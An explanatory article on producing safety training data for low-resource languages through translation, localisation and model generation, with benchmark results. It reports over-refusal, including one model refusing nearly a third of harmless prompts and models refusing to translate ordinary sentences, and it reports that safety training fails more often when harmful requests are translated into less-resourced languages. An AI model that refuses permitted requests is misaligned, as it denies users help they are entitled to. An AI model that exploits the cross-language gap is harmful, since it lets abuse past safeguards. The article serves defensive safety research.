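# Synthetic safety training data for low-resource languages

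## What safety training data is and why most languages have little of it

A large language model is first trained on a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and can then write nearly anything that resembles that text, including scam letters and threats. Developers therefore train it further on examples that teach it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This step is called safety fine-tuning, and the examples are called safety training data. Most published examples are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English.

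The world has more than 7,000 living languages. Only around a hundred have a meaningful presence in AI training data, according to *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective* (Erdocia and Walsh, 2026). A developer who wants safety examples in Hausa or Khmer can translate English ones, have a model generate new ones, or pay native speakers to write them. Examples from a translation program or a language model are synthetic data, and they make up most of the safety data outside the large languages.

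### What one example contains

A training example has a prompt, a response and a label. In a mild case, a user asks, "How do I get into my sister's email account?" and the prompt is labeled "harmful". In the response, the assistant briefly declines to help open someone else's account but says it can explain how the sister could recover it herself. Another example has a similar prompt, "How do I get into my email account?", the label "harmless", and a useful answer about password recovery. A prompt that is worded like a harmful one but is safe to answer is called a harmless counterpart. Without counterparts in the data, a model can do well in training by refusing every question about email accounts.

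The two prompts differ very little, and in some languages they differ even less than in English. In Turkish, *hesabıma* means "into my account" and *hesabına* means "into her account" (or his, or yours). A translation program that gets one letter wrong can turn a harmless prompt into one that an assistant should decline, while leaving it labelled "harmless". This is a label flip, in which translation or localisation changes an example's true status but not its recorded label.

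One way developers use such examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the given response. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of that response. The refusals have to be well written because the model learns their style along with their content, including any clumsy phrasing in a language such as Yoruba.

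Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt with one of them marked as better. For a prompt x with better response a and worse response b, the training program minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss falls when a becomes more likely relative to b than it was at the start. Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a dataset for this purpose in 12 European languages, with over 4,000 pairs per language. For every harmful prompt in RefusEU, the better response refuses and the worse one complies.

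Some safety data is used to train guard models rather than the assistant itself. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and a company can run it before or after the assistant. Its training data needs only text and correct labels, so nobody has to write refusals. A harmful answer is a usable example if it is labeled correctly, whereas SFT on the same answer would teach an assistant to give it. Guard datasets can therefore grow large with less writing. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, CultureGuard, has 386,000 samples in nine languages. A large guard dataset doesn't fill the gap for an assistant by itself, because a person or a model still has to write good responses for the assistant to imitate.

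### How researchers score the result

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers with unsafe content. Over-refusal means refusing a request that is safe to answer. Neither measure is very informative alone, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Researchers rarely read all of the thousands of responses in dozens of languages, so they usually score them with a model judge, a language model that rates translations, labels or responses in place of a person.

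Small differences in definition matter more in low-resource languages than in English, because a model that barely knows a language often gives an irrelevant response that is neither a refusal nor harmful. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) put such responses in a separate category and excluded them from the harmful rate. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts, refuses 50, complies with 20 and answers 30 with nonsense. Its attack success rate is 20%, but its harmful rate under their formula is 20 out of 70, or 29%. A model can also understand a prompt in Swahili and refuse it in English, so some studies report language consistency, the share of responses written in the language of the prompt.

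### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is, roughly, one with little digital text or labelled data. About 90% of living languages qualify, according to Erdocia and Walsh. The definition is harder to apply to languages near the boundary, which are the ones researchers mostly study.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium, and those below 0.1% are low. By this measure Polish is high-resource and Hindi is medium, while Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba are at the bottom of their list. Krasnodębska and colleagues, who compare only European languages, classify Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as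 low-resource. Lemofouet and colleagues count a study of Hindi as low-resource work, and Shen and colleagues list Urdu and Javanese as low-resource.

Results depend on which languages a study classes as low-resource. In the RefusEU tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its safety training as released, gave harmful answers to an average of 2.0% of harmful prompts in six high-resource languages and 18.5% in the six that Krasnodębska and colleagues class as low-resource. Within the low-resource group, the rate was 2.3% for Polish, close to the high-resource average, and about 34% for Slovenian and Latvian. Removing Polish from that group, as Aziz and colleagues' classification would, raises the group's average to 21.7% without any change in the model. A model generated the test prompts separately in each language, so part of the spread may come from the prompts. A claim that a method "works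 for low-resource languages" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the languages were Czech and Polish or Khmer and Yoruba.

A language can lack more than web text. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) distinguish scarcity of data from scarcity of evaluation, where no one has built a test for the language, and from scarcity of institutions that could pay and train annotators. Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers, is commonly classed as low-resource but has its own safety benchmarks. Much of sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia has almost no such benchmarks.

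### How large the gap is

The concern dates from 2023 and 2024, when several groups, including Shen and colleagues, gave models the same harmful requests in widely used and lower-resource languages. Safety training done mainly in English was less effective in other languages, and protection tended to be weaker in languages with less text. Models also gave irrelevant answers more often in lower-resource languages.

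Small open models from 2024 show the same pattern. Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They rarely refused harmless prompts in any group (9.8% on average in low-resource languages), so the drop is specific to harmful requests. The models differed widely in the low-resource languages, where Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful prompts and Qwen 28.8%.

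Results for newer models are less uniform. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) gives the broadest comparison. It tests 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, in 60 languages, and 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, which wrap the request in more elaborate framing, in 44 languages. A model judge scored every response. The table gives attack success rates for the original English prompts and averages for the translated ones, along with over-refusal on harmless counterparts of the HarmBench prompts, all in per cent.

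| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
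| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 25.1 |

The safety gap between English and other languages depends on the model and, to some extent, on the test. Olmo would look perfectly safe to someone who tested it only on the English HarmBench prompts, but it answers about one in seven harmful requests in translation. Qwen3.5 has hardly any gap. Llama-3.3 is less safe in English on both HarmBench and WildGuardMix, while Gemma is less safe in English on HarmBench but safer in English on WildGuardMix. A larger model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap, since the gap is wider for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus than for the 8-billion one.

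The translated averages cover all the languages in the set, German as well as Yoruba, so they don't directly measure results for the low-resource ones. Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced the harmful terms in the translated prompts with others of the same type, so part of each difference may come from wording. The English sample is small, at 200 prompts, and Llama's 13.0% amounts to 26 of them. Olmo's jump from zero is still meaningful despite these limitations, but differences of two or three points deserve less weight.

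GPT-OSS-20B gives almost no harmful answers in any language, but it also refuses nearly a third of the harmless counterparts (last column). The true refusal rate is probably lower, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the dataset's "harmless" labels, but it would still be the highest in that column or close to it.

Closed models vary too. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations from five closed model families in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The other 39 may still fit the older expectation that models are more vulnerable in low-resource languages. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in 78 low-resource languages and found that safe behaviour in English did not carry over reliably.

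The leading laboratories publish little about how safe their models are in low-resource languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and to 99.53% with the instructions used in Anthropic's own app. It refused 0% and 0.34% of harmless requests, respectively. These are strong results, but Anthropic pools the seven languages into one number, so good results in English and French could hide a weakness in Hindi. None of the seven is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds of Aziz and colleagues. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for an earlier model, reports multilingual safety only as a single change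 from the previous version.

### Why the data are hard to collect

Neuwinger and colleagues name four obstacles, and the first is money and time. Native speakers who are willing to read and write harmful material, and able to judge it, are expensive to recruit, and their work is slow compared with the pace of model releases. For example, Neuwinger and colleagues checked a dataset in 60 languages with 600 human judgments, which covered only 11 of the languages and came from one or two raters per language. Without speakers, developers use a model as the judge, or they use back-translation, which means translating a text back into its source language and comparing it with the original. These methods are cheap, but they depend on software that is weakest in these languages.

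Human red-teaming, where people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, produces the best prompts, but it is rarely done at scale in low-resource languages. This is partly because of the first obstacle. It also depends on who organises the work, as Mustafa and Wu's concept of institutional scarcity suggests.

Machine translation gets around the shortage of people, but it keeps the original content, which may not fit the target culture. A seed prompt is the original from which a developer makes translated or reworded versions. If an English seed asks for a fake letter from the US tax office, so does its Hausa translation, even though few people in Kano would ever get such a letter. Localisation means replacing the people, places, groups or customs in a prompt with ones that fit the target culture, and it requires knowledge that the seed doesn't contain. Some harms, such as a slur that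 only one community uses, have no English seed to translate.

The last obstacle is specific to safety data. A language model with good safety training is likely to refuse to write harmful prompts in Amharic, or even to translate existing ones. Better safety training therefore makes a model less useful for generating the examples that would extend this training to other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues designed their dataset largely around this difficulty.

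Mustafa and Wu's survey of 37 benchmarks shows that these obstacles affect safety work more than other language work. Nine of the ten benchmarks that test general ability centre on low-resource languages, compared with 7 of the 27 that test safety. Mustafa and Wu chose the ten partly as models of good method, so the survey probably overstates the difference. Still, such projects show that speakers can be recruited when someone pays for it. One of them, BharatBench, employed linguists in 22 Indian languages, which no safety benchmark for the region has attempted.

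Research on the problem is also thin. Lemofouet and colleagues searched three databases for work on language-model safety in low-resource languages and found about 1,500 records. They kept 50 after removing duplicates, filtering by date and keyword, screening with a language model, and reviewing what remained. So many records were dropped partly because the search was broad, and a query on "multilingual" and "toxicity" returns many unrelated papers. The 50 include work on attacks, benchmarks, guard models and direct edits to model weights, so fewer still tested a way to produce training examples for an assistant.

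## Translating English safety data

The cheapest way to get safety examples in Hausa or Hindi is to translate English ones. A developer can use a conventional translation system, such as Google Translate, or a general language model. Conventional systems translate nearly any text, harmful or not. A language model usually writes smoother sentences and can follow instructions about what to leave untranslated, but it may refuse to translate a threat or an insult.

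### What each kind of translator gets wrong

Language models sometimes refuse to translate even ordinary text. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, on a general translation benchmark. GPT-3.5 returned nothing 109 times (0.55%) and PaLM-2 23 times (0.12%), always on sentences about topics such as drugs, explosives or killing. The target language also mattered, as "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the content filter for Czech.

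Losing half a per cent of a news collection because a model refuses to translate it does little harm. Much of the material in safety data covers subjects that a model may refuse to translate, so refusals would remove many more examples, probably starting with the most serious. Different languages could also end up with different subsets of the same English dataset.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, reports that a small Llama model sometimes refused to translate toxic comments into English. Further training on translation examples reduced these refusals but made later toxicity detection less accurate in some low-resource languages, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean better translations.

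Conventional systems often translate line by line, which weakens the links between sentences, and they can damage code, tables and lists. They are still a common choice for safety data. *CultureGuard* (2025), which describes the nine-language guard dataset mentioned earlier, reports an internal comparison of open and closed systems in which Google's paid translation service did best on the paper's data and languages.

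Both conventional translation systems and language models do much worse as the target language gets smaller. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) compared many systems on ChrF++, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's characters and words match those of a human translation. It grouped languages by how much text exists paired with a translation. From English into high-resource languages, the conventional system NLLB-200 scored 62.9 and the language model Gemma 3 scored 62.6. Into low-resource languages they scored 24.6 and 24.0, and into very low-resource ones 17.5 and 14.8. Scores for different languages aren't strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to account for such a large drop.

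The same two systems did better translating from low-resource languages into English, scoring 32.1 and 34.8, but safety data has to be translated out of English, which is the harder direction. Human raters also gave low scores to translation into low-resource languages. Across 18 directions from better-resourced languages, they gave the strongest existing systems an average of 1.61 out of 5. Meta's new system got 2.99, which is a big improvement but still far from reliable.

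### A hybrid procedure for Hindi

One way to deal with refusals is to use both kinds of translator. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, did this at NVIDIA for a general training set of about 200,000 English examples, which included some safety data. They call Hindi low-resource, although it counts as medium by the Common Crawl thresholds of Aziz and colleagues. Their procedure has four steps:

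1. A guard model labels the English prompts and responses as safe or unsafe.
2. Google's service translates all the unsafe examples, about 5% of the data.
3. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, translates the rest. Its instructions tell it to leave code, web addresses, file paths, mathematical symbols and markup as they are, and to keep the structure of tables and lists. It gets a whole prompt or response at once, so it can keep the sentences connected.
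4. A model judge scores the translations and removes the weaker ones, a step that "Checking the data before training" takes up.

Paul and colleagues call the third step selective translation. It depends on the guard model in the first step. If the guard wrongly marks a harmless example as unsafe, the example goes to Google and may lose some formatting. If the guard misses a harmful example, the example goes to Llama, which may refuse to translate it. Unless the judge catches the refusal, it could end up in the dataset as the Hindi text.

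To compare the translators, Paul and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model on the English data plus a varying number of Hindi examples. They translated one version of the Hindi data with the hybrid procedure and the other entirely with Google. The table gives the results after supervised fine-tuning, with the hybrid version first in each pair.

| Hindi examples added | Open questions (1–5) | Maths (%) | Following instructions (%) | Conversation (1–10) |
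|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 30.10 | 44.17 | 3.44 |
| 20,000 | 4.12 / 4.02 | 38.67 / 36.32 | 45.44 / 43.77 | 4.32 / 4.10 |
| 40,000 | 4.29 / 4.24 | 40.79 / 37.45 | 45.92 / 44.65 | 4.67 / 4.37 |
| 60,000 | 4.29 / 4.13 | 42.15 / 38.36 | 45.44 / 45.04 | 4.30 / 4.26 |
| 80,000 | 4.23 / 3.92 | 40.26 / 39.58 | 45.28 / 45.12 | 4.66 / 4.04 |
| 100,000 | 4.15 / 3.98 | 40.86 / 40.71 | 46.39 / 44.65 | 4.62 / 4.17 |
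| 200,000 | 4.18 / 4.05 | 43.44 / 44.50 | 43.77 / 46.63 | 4.43 / 4.55 |

The hybrid version won all 20 comparisons up to 100,000 examples. At 200,000, Google's version won three of the four. Paul and colleagues conclude that models trained on Llama's translations do better throughout, which doesn't fit the results at 200,000. They drew the sets of up to 100,000 examples from translations that had passed the judge, but didn't filter the 200,000. Because size and filtering changed together, the table can't show which one reversed the result.

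Some of the margins are tiny. With 80,000 examples, the gap on instructions is about one prompt out of 848, and the conversation test has only 40 prompts. Twenty wins in a row still suggest a real advantage for Llama on filtered data, but it is modest compared with the gain from having any Hindi data. Adding 20,000 examples raised the maths score by 8.6 points with the hybrid version and by 6.2 with Google's.

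A model judge also rated the fluency of the trained models' answers, giving the hybrid version 4.50 out of 5 and Google's 4.39. The judge was a Llama derivative, so the difference may just reflect a bias toward the style of a related model.

These tests measure helpfulness, maths, instruction following and fluency, but not safety. Paul and colleagues didn't report how often the trained models refused harmful requests in Hindi. Even if they had, the comparison would have shown little about translating harmful text, because Google translated the unsafe examples in both versions. The hybrid procedure is a sensible way to avoid refusals during translation, but nobody has shown that it produces a safer model. One possible drawback is that, if Google translates the refusals along with the prompts, the model learns to refuse from the less fluent part of its data.

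### What a wrong translation teaches

An English dataset might contain the prompt "Write a message to frighten my roommate into moving out", labelled "harmful", with a response that declines to write a threat and offers to help with a polite request instead. A faithful Swahili translation of the prompt is *Andika ujumbe wa kumtisha mwenzangu wa chumba ili ahame*. A faulty translation might replace *kumtisha* ("to frighten") with *kumshawishi* ("to persuade"). The result would still be good Swahili, so a reviewer who saw only the faulty translation would find nothing wrong with it.

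A mistranslation can turn a harmful prompt into a harmless one while leaving its label and response unchanged. For example, if a request for a threatening letter becomes a request for a persuasive one, supervised fine-tuning teaches the assistant to respond by refusing to write a threat. A guard model trained on the same example learns to classify the harmless request as harmful.

With a preference pair, the damage depends on how the worse response was translated. If it is still a threatening letter, the model learns to prefer a refusal to a threat, which is reasonable even for the mistranslated prompt. If the translator softened the letter too, the model learns to prefer a refusal to a good answer.

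The harmless counterpart asks for a message to persuade the roommate. If the translator writes *kumtisha* ("threaten") instead, a guard model learns to let a request for a threat through. The error does less damage to the assistant, because the stored response is still a polite letter, which is a fairly good answer to someone who asked for a threat. Other prompts don't have this protection. If "my account" becomes "her account", the stored instructions for getting in now help someone break into another person's account.

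The main kinds of error have different effects:

| Error | Example | Effect of the old response on an assistant | Effect of the old label on a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm softened | A threat becomes a polite request | Refuses harmless requests | Flags harmless text |
| Slur lost | A slur becomes the ordinary name of the group | Refuses when a user mentions the group | Flags the group's name and may miss the slur |
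| Idiom taken literally | "Where can I sell a hot phone?" becomes a question about a warm phone | Refuses questions about overheated phones | Flags harmless text |
| Harm added | "Persuade" becomes "frighten" | Helps with a harmful request, if the old answer still fits | Lets harmful text through |
| Prompt unintelligible | The words make no sense together | Learns to refuse, or answer, nonsense | Links the label to nonsense |

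Translation can also make a harmless idiom sound violent. If a translator takes the verb in "How do I kill the lights?" literally, the translated prompt may seem to be about killing, but it is still paired with a helpful answer.

These effects follow from how the training works, but the size of each is unknown because none of the projects in this section trained a model on one kind of error at a time. A few scattered mistakes in a large dataset probably matter little, but translation programs tend to repeat their mistakes. A program that mistranslates "frighten" as "persuade" once may do so in every prompt that contains the word.

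Two terms from Alastruey and colleagues cover most of the table. Added toxicity means that a translation has more toxic content than its source, and deleted toxicity means that it has less. They measured only added toxicity because, in their experience, users of translation mind it more. Using an automatic classifier on 207 languages, they flagged added toxicity in at most 1.10% of translations into English and at most 0.07% of translations from English.

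These low rates suggest that translation should rarely add insults to harmless counterparts. They don't show whether harmful prompts stay harmful, because the source sentences were deliberately non-toxic and contained nothing toxic for a translator to delete. The classifier would also miss many label flips, since it looks for profanity and for language that incites hate, violence or abuse, and a question about someone else's email account contains neither.

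General quality scores may not help much either. In one of Alastruey and colleagues' examples, a Swedish sentence about a cucumber was translated into English with "tomato" instead of "cucumber". This is a serious error under their human scoring guidelines, but it hardly lowered the automatic scores because the rest of the sentence was correct. The faulty Swahili prompt might also score well, since eight of its nine words are right.

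### Keeping an insult insulting

Language models that don't refuse to translate a text may still tone it down. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this when translating Singlish comments into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Here the language with little data is the source, Singlish, an everyday language of Singapore that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and other languages.

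Three language models each translated 20 sentences, some harmful and some not, and annotators picked the acceptable versions or wrote their own. In two more rounds, the annotators narrowed these to one translation per sentence. The models produced nine of the 20 final translations in Chinese and nine in Tamil, but only two in Malay, where annotators often preferred colloquial spellings that the models hadn't used.

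Ge and colleagues then included these translations as examples in the translating model's instructions. They also told the model to analyse the tone and slang of a sentence before translating it, and not to make the result more polite than the original. They compared four language models with this set-up and chose GPT-4o mini. Varying the number of examples from 5 to 20 changed the similarity scores by less than a point.

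They chose the model by semantic similarity. A separate program turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score for two texts with vectors a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score near 1 (100 in the table) means the program treats the texts as nearly the same in meaning. Ge and colleagues compared each Singlish sentence with its translation and with a back-translation into Singlish. Afterwards, people rated 200 machine translations per language, along with the 20 human-selected ones, from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone.

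| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to source, human-selected translations | 66.62 | 72.89 | 30.80 |
| Similarity to source, GPT-4o mini | 69.50 | 72.75 | 29.50 |
| Similarity after back-translation, GPT-4o mini | 77.10 | 80.14 | 80.54 |
| Human rating, GPT-4o mini | 3.83 | 4.09 | 2.49 |
| Human rating, human-selected translations | 4.07 | 4.08 | 3.30 |

The method worked well for Malay and fairly well for Chinese. It failed for Tamil by the human ratings, even though Tamil had the highest back-translation score of the three. Raters described many Tamil translations as flat or sanitised, with softened insults and polite forms in place of rude ones, even where the literal meaning was right.

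Back-translation may have hidden this because the same model translated in both directions with the same instructions, which ask for a rude and informal tone. It could have put back some of the rudeness that the Tamil had lost. Direct similarity wasn't informative for Tamil either, since even the human-selected translations scored only about 31.

Ge and colleagues point out that only two people rated the Tamil and that both tended to give low scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human-selected translations still scored 0.8 points higher than the machine's. Their second reason is that much Singlish slang has no direct Tamil equivalent. People can soften a text too. The volunteers who wrote the example translations worked in the public sector, and Ge and colleagues found them stricter about offensive language than the students who did the final ratings.

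In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) used the same method to build RabakBench, a safety test for Singapore. They translated 1,341 Singlish examples into the three languages and kept the original labels. If an insult loses its force in Tamil but is still labelled "unsafe", a guard model that correctly passes it is marked wrong. In a training set, the same example would teach the guard model to flag polite Tamil.

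The ratings combine meaning and tone in one number, so they don't show how many labels became wrong. Ge and colleagues also tested only language models, so it isn't known whether Google's service would have kept more of the insults in Tamil. This matters for Paul and colleagues' procedure, which relies on Google for this kind of text.

### Translation on a large scale

Three guard-model projects translated far more text than anyone could check by hand. The best documented is *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which translated an English safety dataset into 16 languages, producing 1.47 million examples. To save money, the team used two open systems, TowerInstruct for the nine languages it supports and NLLB for the other seven. They split long texts into chunks, translated each one separately and joined the results. The labels came from the English versions.

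GPT-4o rated translations of 1,725 test prompts and their responses. The best translator depended on the language. In Chinese, GPT-4o rated 401 of NLLB's prompt translations as bad, compared with 162 of TowerInstruct's. In Hindi, which TowerInstruct doesn't support, it rated 1,691 of TowerInstruct's prompt translations as bad, compared with only 69 of NLLB's.

The type of text mattered too. In Spanish, NLLB produced bad translations of 68 prompts but 441 responses, perhaps because responses are longer and lose coherence when translated in chunks. Bad responses do less damage in this data, which is for a guard model, than they would in data for an assistant.

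Kumar and colleagues also had three annotators check each of 50 examples per language. The average quality score was 81 out of 100, and the majority labels for the translation and the English nearly always matched (an agreement of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). This is the most direct evidence in any of these projects that translation preserves labels, but it has limits. The same annotators labelled both versions, which makes matching answers more likely. Fifty examples are also too few to find rare errors. Even if none of the 50 labels flipped, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. None of the languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds, and Kumar and colleagues say they couldn't extend the method to such languages because they lacked good enough models.

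The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million examples. The team used its own translation model, Qwen-MT, to translate part of the set into 15 additional languages. It checked the translations by looking for output that mixed languages, using a model judge and reviewing a random sample by hand. The resulting guard model supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up about 95% of the training data. For most of the others, the model has to apply what it learned from languages with more data.

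In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) made that kind of transfer their main method. They translated about 30,000 English examples into 12 languages and relied on similarities between languages to cover 100. They chose a translator for each group of languages: a specialised model for Indian languages, GPT-4.1 for other low-resource ones, and the best of three systems for large ones. They call all their training languages high-resource, although these include Swahili, which is near the bottom of Aziz and colleagues' list.

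On six safety tests, the larger CREST model had an average F1 score (which combines missed harmful texts and false alarms) of 86.3 in English and 83.9 in Hausa, a language it had no safety training in. The Hausa tests were also machine-translated, and Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this limits what the scores mean. If a translator softens threats in the same way in training and test data, a guard model can score well even if neither set contains a real threat in the language. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test with naturally collected text, the same model scored 56.8. That test also differs in content, so translation can't account for the whole drop.

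Projects with human correction are much smaller. XSafety, a test set that some researchers also use for training, has 28,000 prompts in ten languages, most of them widely spoken. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), professionals proofread the machine translations twice, and over 99% of a random 10% sample then passed inspection.

In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had bilingual students correct NLLB's translations into Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada and Assamese. The students checked whether each prompt kept its meaning and harmful structure and suited the culture. They corrected 1,400 translations, about a thousandth of the number in PolyGuard.

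## Generating and localising harmful prompts with a language model

A developer can have a language model write new prompts in the target language or replace foreign details in existing prompts with local ones, as well as translating English prompts. Apart from the refusals described earlier, the main difficulty is that the model may know little about the language's speakers.

Three projects have used language models to build datasets of harmful prompts. Krasnodębska and colleagues generated the RefusEU prompts directly in each language. NVIDIA's *CultureGuard* project adapted English prompts to other cultures before translating them. Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp by removing the harmful words from English prompts, translating the rest and filling the gaps in the target language.

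### Writing prompts directly in each language

Self-Defence (Deng et al., 2024) was an early system that used a language model to produce multilingual safety data. The model received a few English examples, wrote more, both unsafe and ordinary, and translated them into other languages. The prompts were new, but the non-English ones were all translations from English.

For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues translated only the instructions to the generator. Each instruction combines a harm category, a specific activity within it and a writing style. The 14 categories come from Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. The 10 styles, which include youth slang, local dialect and song lyrics, come from Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method for testing models with varied prompts. Categories and styles alone give 140 combinations, and the activities add more. Under "non-violent crimes", for example, the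 generator wrote a question in Slovenian about how to fill in a false insurance claim.

The Polish instructions came from an earlier project, and the translation service DeepL translated them into the other 11 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues then compared two generators on 500 prompts per language. The table gives the percentage of prompts that were unsafe, and therefore usable, in four of the languages.

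| Language | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6 | 73.8 |
| Polish | 97.0 | 38.8 |
| Slovenian | 71.0 | 20.6 |
| Czech | 61.6 | 33.8 |

Nearly all the output was in the requested language, so the differences come from what the models wrote. A low percentage of unsafe prompts can mean that the model refused or that it wrote prompts too mild to count as unsafe. Refusals alone don't explain Llama's results well. Safety training usually works less well in smaller languages, so Llama would be expected to refuse less often in Slovenian than in English, but it produced far fewer unsafe prompts in Slovenian. It may have been worse at following the instruction in Slovenian, or the labelling may have missed more of the unsafe prompts.

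The translated instructions could also have contributed. Mistral did much better in Polish, the language of the original instructions, than in closely related Czech. But it did equally well in English, where the instructions were also translated.

Developers can tolerate a low yield because generating prompts is inexpensive. Krasnodębska and colleagues generated over 100,000 prompts per language and ended up with just over 4,000 pairs after filtering both prompts and responses. A developer could discard an even larger share in a language such as Khmer if the surviving prompts were good. RefusEU can't show whether they would be, since all its languages are European and have far more text than Khmer.

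The surviving prompts are unevenly spread across the 14 categories. Each language has 2,889 training prompts, and 61% of them come from five categories with 350 each. Hate has only 48 and self-harm 35. The shortage of hate prompts is a particular weakness because slurs and hostile stereotypes differ so much between countries.

The styles added less variety than the design suggests. A researcher checked 100 examples per language and found the requested style in as few as 61 (Polish) and as many as 88 (Latvian). One reason is that the instructions let the generator ignore a style that didn't suit the topic. The researcher also read the examples in English machine translation, which can remove slang, dialect and misspellings, so the true figures may be higher.

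The instruction contains no request for local content, so such content appears only when the generator happens to associate it with the language. One Slovak prompt cites a numbered Slovak law on intellectual property, but no step in the procedure checks whether the law exists.

### Adapting prompts in English before translation

*CultureGuard* starts from an English safety dataset and produces versions in Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The procedure, before its final quality filters, has four steps:

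1. A Llama-based model from NVIDIA separates culture-bound texts from general ones. A text is culture-bound if it refers to the customs, places, festivals or ethnic identities of a particular region or group. "What steps should I take to rob a house?" is general, while a request for another joke about Jews is culture-bound.
2. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, rewrites the culture-bound texts for the target culture, still in English. It changes names, places, food, idioms and the like, with instructions to preserve the intent, the approximate length and the level of harm. For India, the request about Jews might become one about Sardars, a common term for Sikh men.
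3. A jury of four models labels the adapted text as safe or unsafe. The text stays in the dataset only if the majority label matches the label of the original.
4. Google's service translates the texts.

The earlier request for a fake letter from the US tax office would presumably count as culture-bound. In a Hindi version, Mixtral could replace the US tax office with India's Income Tax Department.

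NVIDIA's team did the adaptation in English because open models performed worse in other languages. This makes sense for facts about a country, which a model may know mainly from English text. It works less well for puns, dialect or an insult that exists only in Hindi. *CultureGuard* acknowledges that the method covers ideas and social customs but not the linguistic side of culture.

The separation step has a reported accuracy of 95.32%, and the adaptations received an average quality rating of 3.74 out of 5. GPT-4o produced both the reference labels for the accuracy figure and the quality ratings, so neither number measures agreement with people from the target cultures. The team checked a small subset by hand and found the adaptations meaningful, but published no scores for this check.

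The accuracy figure also combines two errors with different effects. If the model marks a culture-bound prompt as general, the prompt goes to translation with its American details intact. If it marks a general prompt as culture-bound, Mixtral rewrites the prompt unnecessarily, which is mostly harmless.

The team found that Mixtral sometimes failed to adapt a text properly, returning it unchanged or with only superficial changes. The jury is unlikely to catch these failures, because a text that has hardly changed will nearly always keep its label.

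The jury is more likely to remove the adaptations that matter most. A remark may be innocuous in the United States but inflammatory in India. The adapted version, labelled "unsafe", would be valuable in a Hindi dataset, but the matching rule would remove it because the original was labelled "safe". The rule reasonably protects against label flips, but it limits the dataset to harms recognised in both cultures. Keeping the new label instead would preserve such cases, but it would mean trusting four models to judge what offends people in India.

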